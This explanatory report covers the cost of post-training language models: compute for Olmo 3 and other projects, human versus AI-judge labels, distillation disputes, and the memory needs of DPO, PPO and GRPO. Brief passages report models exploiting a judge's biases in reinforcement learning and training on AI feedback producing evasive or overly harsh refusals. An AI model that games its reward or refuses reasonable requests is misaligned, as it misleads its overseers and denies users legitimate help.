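Morrison and colleagues attribute the high development share to the number of stages, since developers must work out the data and settings for each one. In a similar count for earlier models, which had a simpler recipe centred on pretraining, Morrison and other colleagues found that development took about half of the computing, compared with 82% for Olmo 3.

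Even so, Ai2 had to economise. It worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32B model. For reinforcement learning, the team reused the smaller model's mix of prompts because it lacked the time and computing power to design another. Ettinger and colleagues say these experiments were too long and expensive to test every combination of datasets and algorithms. A lab with more money would probably have spent more on post-training.

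The multiplier also depends on how many models share the research. A team that wanted only the 7B Instruct model would have needed many of the same experiments, but its final runs would have taken only a few thousand GPU-hours. Its multiplier could easily have been in the hundreds if it had started from nothing.

### Reusing a recipe

Ai2 released its data, code and intermediate models, so another developer can skip most of this work. The amount it can skip depends on the stage at which it starts.

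| What the developer does | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats only the Instruct stages, from Ai2's shared 32B checkpoint | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Repeats all Instruct post-training, from the 32B base | 25,198 | $50,000 |
| Repeats all Think post-training, from the 32B base | 114,631 | $229,000 |
| Devises the recipe for all four models | 1,779,534 | $3.56 million |

A developer that only wants the finished model can download that too, for free. Repeating the recipe makes sense for a developer that wants to change part of it, perhaps by adding refusal examples or using a different base model, but the low figures are then less realistic. Ettinger and colleagues report that they needed several experiments to find good settings for each base model. For the 32B model's reasoning SFT, they tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Those tests took almost 37,000 GPU-hours,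 or $74,000, about twice the cost of the two runs they kept. A developer with a new base model should expect to repeat at least some of them.

Reuse also saves the cost of creating data. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to write synthetic examples for SFT and DPO and to remove reinforcement-learning prompts that were too easy. The $3.56 million excludes this work. Frontier's AMD processors are much slower than H100s, and Morrison and colleagues count each half of a chip as a separate GPU, so the $2 rate would be far too high. Even at 40 cents an hour, the work would cost $1.9 million. Most small firms have no access to a public supercomputer on this scale. They can use Ai2's data, but a firm that needs different data will have to pay to create it.

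Ai2 had already reused its own recipe. Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, followed about a month later. When asked on Interconnects how the team had got from one to the other so quickly, Lambert replied that they "just applied the recipe." Lambert also estimated on Interconnects that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, even without purchased human data. Lambert gives no breakdown, but most of the money presumably went on staff and computing.

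Olmo 3 took longer because Ai2 had to fit reasoning into Tülu 3's three-stage recipe. Lambert considers this easier than rebuilding DeepSeek's R1 recipe but thinks it limits how much further the model can improve. Lambert also finds even a fully documented recipe hard to modify. Other organisations have asked Lambert for advice on their recipes, and Lambert replies that useful advice would require studying the details for twenty hours a week. The published files save a smaller developer GPU-hours, but the developer still needs people who understand why the recipe works.

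### What large developers spend

In January 2025, Lambert guessed that Meta's post-training costs rose from well under $1 million for the original LLaMA in early 2023, which had only instruction tuning, to more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024, with Llama 2 in between. These are an outsider's guesses about older models, based mainly on staff and data costs, with computing adding to the totals. Lambert puts the Llama 3.1 post-training team at about 200 people. If each cost $250,000 a year, staff alone would cost $50 million a year, so the Llama 3.1 guess may well be too low.

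Company accounts give a better idea of how much large developers spend on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares how much two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. It uses documents the companies published before they went public, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

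| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The comparable share for Olmo 3 is 17.8%, within the same range even though Ai2 is much smaller than OpenAI. The company figures include pretraining, basic research and synthetic data, so they can't be used to calculate a multiplier for post-training alone, but they make it unlikely that Ai2 was unusually wasteful.

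Denain and Wu also argue that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can read published research, train on the outputs of leading models, or focus on approaches that competitors have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this argument, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research spending behind those models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

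### What followers spent in 2026

Smaller projects test more directly whether followers use less computing power. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. RLVR took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, while continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together took 327. Writing rollouts took up more than 80% of each step in the main stage of reinforcement learning, much as it did at Ai2. But failed attempts increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning by less than half, whereas development multiplied Ai2's by about 12. This comparison somewhat overstates the Cantonese project's advantage, because Ai2's count also includes small experiments and searches for good settings.

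*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an even cheaper follow-up, a model that researches a question and writes a report on it. Training cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu, an earlier open model of the same kind. After 140 training steps, it matched the average score DR Tulu reached after 1,900. Much of the saving came from better training data, but the $1,700 doesn't appear to include the cost of the experiments that led to that data.

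A simpler recipe may also need less development. *It's All Training* (2026) replaces the usual sequence of stages with a single stage on synthetic data. The project used 16,044 GPU-hours, 62% of them for exploratory work. Ai2 recorded an exploratory share of at least 91% for each post-training stage, but the figures are hard to compare because most of the computing for this project's final version went into producing the data.

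For a company that trains its own base model, post-training can be a very small part of the computing bill. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from Engineering Group, an Italian technology company. The whole project took about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and cost an estimated €500,000. Fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000 of those hours, or €8,000. This stage still lasted around ten days because much of it was generating text and testing the model, which ran the GPUs far below full speed.

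Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, show why a cheap final run can be misleading. Their company, Gnani.AI, adapted an open Nvidia model to eight Indian languages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took about 17,200 GPU-hours, while the final reinforcement-learning run took only 763, or about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The final run improved the model's mathematics, science and instruction-following, but it also taught the model to answer in the wrong language. On a test where answers must be taken from Indian-language texts, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because the reward did not require the model to reply in the question's language.

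A separate experiment that rewarded the model for using the right language fixed the problem, but it weakened the model's English more, and Gnani released the first version. The published GPU-hours exclude this experiment and all discarded runs and tests. A developer who copied the $1,500 run without checking each language could easily have missed the fault, and fixing it would have meant paying for more runs.

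### The price of reinforcement learning at the top

The most expensive recent open models cost far more to post-train. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $0.9 million for the 310-billion-parameter Flash model and $2.6 million for Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. Neither figure appears to include earlier experiments, supervised fine-tuning or building the training tasks. If Xiaomi's multiplier for reinforcement learning were as high as Ai2's, Pro would have cost more than $30 million, but Xiaomi had earlier models to build on and may have needed far fewer experiments.

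Most of the tasks involved using tools to write software, complete office work or find security flaws, so the computing power went mainly to capability training. A single rollout contained 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts and up to 3.7 billion tokens, so five to seven steps processed as much text as all of the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 32B Think model.

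Xiaomi spent 43.8% of Pro's costs on generating rollouts and 43.5% on training on them. It kept its GPUs busier by interrupting unfinished rollouts when a batch was full and resuming them later. The remaining 12.7%, about $330,000, went to grading. For many tasks, an automatic test could show only whether a solution worked, so Xiaomi had a model compare the solutions to each task and reward the better ones. AI feedback becomes a substantial expense when the judge model has to examine thousands of long outputs at every step.

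## Comparisons of human and AI-generated feedback

A person's label for one comparison costs $1 to $20, and a judge model's usually costs about a cent or less. The best way to test whether the judge's labels are as good for training is to train two copies of a model, changing only who labelled the answers, and ask people which copy they prefer. Few teams have done this, partly because they would also have to buy the human labels. Most studies only measure how often a judge agrees with people, and high agreement doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the judge's labels will behave well.

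### How a judge model labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google explained the procedure in detail. One of their tasks was comparing summaries of Reddit posts.

1. The prompt starts with instructions that define a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. The post and two summaries come next, with a request to explain which summary is better.
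3. The judge writes its reasoning, which averaged 61 tokens. A script adds this to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=".
4. The script reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescales them so that they add up to one.
5. The script repeats all of this with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the two results.

If the judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 50% when A comes second, the final label is the average, 70% for A and 30% for B. The reward model trains on those percentages. According to Lambert, newer judges more often write out their reasoning and then just name a winner.

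Swapping the order of the answers matters because judges tend to favour answers in a certain position. Lee and colleagues measured this bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 56% |

When the large judge chose the same position whichever summary was there, it nearly always chose the first, while the two smaller judges nearly always chose the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias, but it doesn't show which summary is better if the judge chose by position alone. Many of the extra-small judge's labels would therefore be close to 50–50, and a reward model would learn very little from them.

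Human annotators agreed with each other on 73–77% of these comparisons, slightly below the large judge's 78%, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the original annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably improve the judge's agreement, and adding eight worked examples reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%. A developer therefore needs some human labels to check whether its judge and prompt work.

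### Constitutional AI

In the best-known early use of AI feedback, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to get harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer according to a principle picked at random, and then rewrote the answer. It did this four times for each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

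In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose the less harmful one according to another randomly picked principle. As in RLHF, these choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, which made the trained model's answers too extreme. The researchers got better results by forcing the probabilities to stay between 40% and 60%.

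The method still used a lot of human work. The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. At $5 a comparison, the helpfulness comparisons would cost about $680,000, and using people instead of the judge for harmlessness would add about $910,000. AI feedback would therefore save a little over half the total cost of the labels.

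Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison put the model trained on human labels at somewhat of a disadvantage. Its annotators had picked the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas by the final test Anthropic was telling crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the refusal. New human labels under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, but they would have required another round of data collection. With a judge model, the researchers only had to rewrite the principles and rerun the labelling.

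Too much training on AI feedback also made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to its refusals, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction.

### The first direct comparison

In work first released in 2023, Lee and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of the labels, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. They trained copies of the extra-small PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning, using either existing human labels or labels from the large PaLM 2 model for the same pairs. Human evaluators then compared the results with a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The figures in parentheses are corrected for answer length, since evaluators tend to prefer longer answers.

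| Task and measure | SFT only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often evaluators preferred them to the SFT model's | | 73% (61%) | 71% (59%) |
| Helpful dialogue: how often evaluators preferred it to the SFT model's | | 64% (61%) | 63% (61%) |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% (78%) | 88% (91%) |

On the first two tasks, the differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, but evaluators only marked each answer as harmful or harmless, so a model that refused too many reasonable requests could have scored well.

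Reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels (76.0% versus 67.8% for helpful dialogue), but reinforcement learning with either kind of reward model produced about equally good models. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

Even with an extra-small judge, the same size as the model in training, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with the judge, which scored every rollout from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge evenly split between 7 and 9 gives an 8. This raised the figure to 74%. It also avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the trained model changes. But the judge has to run throughout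 reinforcement learning, which is how Xiaomi's grading bill reached about $330,000.

The experiment used small models from 2023 that wrote short summaries and chat replies. It showed that AI labels could replace human ones for such tasks, but it didn't cover mathematics, programming or advice that only an expert can check.

### Recalculating the price of an AI label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. Their AI figure used GPT-4's price in 2023, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written:

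2 orders × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057

The human figure multiplied the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an average post and its two summaries. It left out the cost of training annotators and was lower than the price of even the cheapest human labels in 2026. The AI figure also left out about half the cost of the procedure described above, because it omitted the step in which the judge processes the prompt a second time to choose an answer. With that step included, the label would have cost about $0.11.

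The same calculation works for any model. Each label takes 1,660 input tokens and 122 output tokens if the judge processes the prompt only once in each order. Prices for late-2026 models vary widely, so the last three rows use assumed prices. The final row also includes a long chain of reasoning.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Tokens written per label | Cost per label | 100,000 labels |
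|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $30 / $60 | 122 | $0.057 | $5,700 |
| Cheap model | $0.50 / $2 | 122 | $0.001 | $110 |
| Expensive model | $5 / $25 | 122 | $0.011 | $1,100 |
| Expensive model, long reasoning | $5 / $25 | 4,000 | $0.108 | $10,800 |

Lambert's 2026 estimate of less than a cent fits the cheaper rows, but it is based on GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model. An AI judge that reasons at length can cost as much per label as GPT-4 did in 2023, even though its tokens are cheaper. That would still be about a fiftieth of the cost of a $5 human comparison. Price is therefore rarely a reason to choose human labelers, and the decision depends on whether the labels are right.

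### Where cheap labels go wrong

A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble telling which answer to it is correct. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent used GPT-3.5 to label answers in Chinese and English, and had people check samples of 500 pairs. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of open questions, but it did only about as well as chance on mathematics problems (55.55%) and multiple-choice questions (48.13%). It tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

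After the new model was trained on those labels, evaluators preferred its answers to the old model's more often than before, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The answers had improved in style but become less accurate.

Li and colleagues fixed much of this with reference answers, which many open datasets already include. The judge first checked each final answer against the reference. Correct answers beat wrong ones, and the judge compared reasoning only when both answers were correct. Two wrong answers counted as a tie. Accuracy rose to 80.0% on mathematics and 82.21% on multiple choice, and after training the satisfaction rate was 2.08 points above its starting level. The test had only 240 prompts, so the earlier fall amounts to about eleven prompts and this rise to about five, and chance may account for part of the difference.

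With the improved method, AI labelling of all 36 pairs among nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.35, compared with ¥0.32 for the basic method. Li and colleagues put the cost of human labelling at about ¥150 a prompt, though 36 pairs at their stated rate of ¥6.3 each would cost ¥227. Either figure is more than 400 times the AI cost.

When a question has no single correct answer, a rubric can partly replace a reference answer. People often write rubrics, at perhaps $200 each, but models can write them too. Lambert reproduces a prompt for having a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each science question, weighted by importance, with the reference answer as a guide. The judge can then look for specific facts and has less room to reward good presentation. But if the model that writes the rubric lacks knowledge of the subject, the judge will consistently apply the rubric's mistakes.

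### Paying people only for the hard cases

Another approach is to let an AI judge label everything and pay people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) found those labels with a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels. The team ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's label. Where the scores strongly contradicted a label, the method reversed it automatically, because it was very likely to be wrong. People labelled the uncertain pairs ranked just above those. The next reward model was trained on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the pairs that had been easy for the first model. The team repeated the process for several rounds.

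People supplied 6% of the labels for Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% for the Reddit summaries. The table shows how often the model trained on each set of labels beat an SFT model.

| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
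| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues found that, on dialogue, training on GPT-4o's labels alone was no better than skipping preference training, whereas Lee and colleagues had found a clear benefit from AI labels on related data. The studies used different judges, models and training methods, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Xu and colleagues used an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide which answers won, and their result would be more convincing if people had judged the answers.

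The possible saving is still large. For 100,000 comparisons at $5 each, paying people to label 6% of them costs $30,000 instead of $500,000, and the AI labels add about $1,000. Each round also takes GPU-hours to train another reward model, and the annotators have to wait while it trains.

A project can also save money by choosing more informative pairs for annotators to compare. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated annotators ranking 100 items. Their method uses the results of each round to choose the next pairs, as in a chess tournament. It looks for the pairs whose outcomes are least certain, meaning those with the highest value of p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.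 At $5 per comparison, that is less than $12,500 for the method and more than $87,500 for random pairing.

Real projects probably can't save that much. Each simulated item had one true score, but real annotators may disagree about a close pair because they want different things. Preference data also usually contains only a few answers to each of many prompts, so there is less to gain from a long tournament among the same items.

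### Safety, expert and multilingual prompts

In recent studies, judges have agreed with people quite well on whether an answer is unsafe. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI, a judge agreed with six human annotators 86.7% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.71. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the judge, though they labelled only 90 examples in total.

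Agreement was higher still in *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text. GPT-4o matched the majority of human annotators on 93.9% of labels for how harmful an item was, and an average of 92.4% of labels for the responses. Each of the 35 annotators labelled 20 examples.

Languages other than English look somewhat harder. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 model outputs that GPT-4o had labelled as safe, unsafe, refusals or ambiguous. Kappa averaged 0.63 across languages, and some of the disagreements were over borderline cases. The annotators' guidelines closely followed GPT-4o's instructions, which may have increased agreement. A developer with users in one of these languages would need the figure for that language, since the judge could do badly in it even if the average is good.

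Labels also depend on which judge assigns them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared AI judges on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that any two of them gave conflicting labels for 10–20% of the examples. Even models from the same family disagreed. Human annotators probably disagree more, according to earlier research the paper cites.

Expert feedback is not necessarily more reliable. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight factors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when their ratings are nearly unrelated. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable.

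The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them held.

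That study shows that agreement with "an expert" can mean very different things depending on the expert, but it included no AI judge, so it doesn't show that a model would do better. A developer building a mental health chatbot has to choose an approach before buying labels from anyone. An AI judge with written principles might then follow that approach more consistently than three psychiatrists with different views, but someone qualified would still have to check the results.

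All these studies compare labels without training a model on them. The labels mostly record whether a single answer is acceptable, which is easier to judge than which of two acceptable answers is better.

### Noise, bias and the case for human labels

Many practitioners now treat AI labels as good enough for most purposes. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after early debates about whether it worked. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and to expect to add human feedback if the project grows. Special judge models exist, but documented training recipes seldom use them because the leading general models already judge well.

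Sceptics worry more about an AI judge repeating the same mistakes than about how many it makes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Asking one AI judge three times doesn't help in the same way, because it will probably repeat its mistakes. When Lee and colleagues averaged sixteen chains of reasoning from their judge, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

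Reinforcement learning makes a consistent mistake in the feedback worse because the model being trained learns to exploit it. GPT-3.5's preference for polished answers is one example. Models also tend to rate their own writing higher, so if one model writes some of the answers and judges all of them, the model being trained may mostly learn to copy its style. If many small developers use the same judge, their models will probably share the faults it misses.

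But the rule of thumb overstates the value of human labels. Anthropic's annotators consistently rewarded evasive replies because of how the company framed the question. The psychiatrists' differences were also systematic, so hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't remove them. Human labels are most useful when the developer knows whose judgement it wants and can explain the task clearly.

The other main argument for the value of human data is that leading developers keep spending money on it. Lambert reports that they treat human preference data as an important competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well. The studies may understate the value of human data, because few universities can afford data of the quality that leading companies buy. But most of what the companies buy from data vendors isn't comparisons, and Lambert suggests that some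 of the advantage could come from having realistic prompts or feedback from users. A large company may also pay millions of dollars for an improvement too small for a start-up to notice, so its spending doesn't show that a smaller developer needs to do the same.

Small teams have made good use of AI feedback. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University, used GPT-4 to rate several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wave of DPO training. Anyone could download it, so later projects didn't have to pay for labels.

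*Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) adapts Constitutional AI to shape a model's personality. Maiya and colleagues wrote short constitutions for 11 personas and trained three small open-weight models to adopt them. One persona was malevolent, which illustrates Lee and colleagues' earlier warning that cheap methods for shaping a model's behaviour also work for people with bad intentions.

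### Depending on another developer's model

A smaller developer that uses AI feedback relies less on data vendors but more on the owner of the model that judges the responses. The labels are that model's outputs, and Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on them can count as a form of distillation.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from training an AI model on its models' outputs without permission, according to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a German-language report. The company's commercial terms also forbid using its services to build a competing product or train competing models. Read literally, the usage policy would require a start-up to get permission before using Claude to label preference data, even for a product that doesn't compete with Anthropic.

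It isn't clear that copyright law would prevent distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. The supplier can also close a small company's account, which is a more immediate concern for the company than a lawsuit.

The disputes of 2026 mostly involved large companies. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders takes 200,000 exchanges, about 1% of the February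 figure.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but argues that models distilled illicitly probably won't keep the original's safeguards. This worry is reasonable when someone copies programming or scientific ability, but less so when a developer asks Claude which of two answers is safer, since that developer is trying to copy the safeguards. The terms, as KIberblick describes them, make no exception for this use.

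Restrictions have tightened. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Closed models have also stopped returning their full chains of reasoning, according to Lambert. This is a bigger problem for developers who want worked examples for fine-tuning than for those who only need a model to judge responses.

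Legitimate customers may be wrongly accused of distillation. KIberblick describes an anonymous post from November 2026 whose author said that Anthropic had accused their firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The author said the firm trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had prompted the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story, and Anthropic hadn't commented two days later. Still, an automated system could easily flag a customer for labelling thousands of pairs with nearly identical prompts.

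Some developers avoid using other companies' outputs altogether. ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). A start-up with less money and time would find that harder. Lambert is sceptical of the alarm over distillation and warned in a May 2026 essay that a hasty response to the leading labs' claims could harm the wider AI field.

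An open-weight judge avoids most of these problems, as long as its licence allows developers to train on its outputs. The developer runs the model on its own or rented GPUs, so no supplier can withdraw or change the judge during a project. The developer can also see the judge's full reasoning, which is one reason Lambert gives for the growing use of open models as teachers.

The computing is affordable. If a server with eight H100s labels one pair a second, 100,000 labels take about 28 hours and cost roughly $440 at $2 per GPU-hour, or $660 at the late-November rate. Checking the AI judge against human labels costs much more. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task to test their prompts, and 3,000 new comparisons at $5 each would cost $15,000. A developer could start with a few hundred comparisons, chosen from the cases where a wrong label would do the most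 harm.

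## Experiments with cheaper training algorithms

Replacing human labels with AI ones doesn't change the cost of computing, because the developer still has to train a model on them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several algorithms that need less memory or fewer GPU-hours than the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The best evidence on them comes from controlled experiments that use the same starting model and data and change only the algorithm. Most of these experiments use models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and score the results automatically, so they are weaker evidence about very large models or about what users would prefer.

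### Why PPO needs four models

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, to maximise the RLHF objective, r(x, y) − β × KL (reward minus a penalty for drift). PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, which is the model being trained; the reward model; the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model; and a value model, which predicts the final score of an unfinished answer.

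PPO uses a value model because the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Suppose the value model predicts a score of 1.0 for a half-written answer, and the finished answer scores 1.5. The second half went better than predicted, so PPO makes its tokens more probable, in proportion to the 0.5 difference. PPO also limits each update. At the usual setting, it stops encouraging increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer.

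These predictions become outdated as the policy improves, so the value model has to train too, which means it takes about as much memory as a policy of the same size. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started their value model as a copy of the reward model, which is common practice.

### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They derived it with a short piece of algebra, in which π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y after prompt x, and πref(y|x) is the reference model's.

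1. For any reward r, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / πref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. This is useful because nobody could calculate Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer.
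4. Putting the result into the reward model's training penalty gives a penalty for the policy itself, where A is the answer the annotator chose and B is the one the annotator rejected:

−log σ( β log[π(A|x) / πref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / πref(B|x)] )

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the penalty is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the number inside σ becomes 0.139 and the penalty falls to 0.626.

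Only the policy and the reference model remain in memory, and the training loop looks much like supervised fine-tuning.

The disadvantage is that the penalty depends only on answers in the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a 50% chance each and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time has a perfect DPO score, even though nobody judged the third answer. PPO would avoid this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes writes an answer the reference model never writes. Real models are less extreme, but DPO can still move probability towards answers that no annotator saw.

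### What GRPO and LoRA leave out

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is still reinforcement learning but has no value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected score. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and score 1, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the computing used to produce them is wasted. Dropping the value model saves memory, but GRPO still has to generate rollouts.

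LoRA can be combined with any of these algorithms. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to give a new matrix W + γBA, where γ is a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so LoRA trains only about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The added weights are called an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so a developer using DPO or PPO doesn't need a separate reference copy.

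### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

In a standard setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory. The weight and its gradient (the direction in which to change it) take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages used in the updates take 4 each. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. The table assumes that all the models in a run are the same size and that an H100 has 80 GB of memory.

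| Method | Training | Frozen | Memory at 7B | H100s | Memory at 70B | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference | 252 GB | 4 | 2,520 GB | 32 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference | 140 GB | 2 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | 2 | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| DPO with LoRA | Adapter | Base model, also used as reference | just over 14 GB | 1 | just over 140 GB | 2 |

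These figures are minimums because they leave out activations (the intermediate results a GPU stores while it processes text) and the extra memory needed for writing rollouts. GRPO with an automatic check instead of a reward model needs the same 126 GB as DPO.

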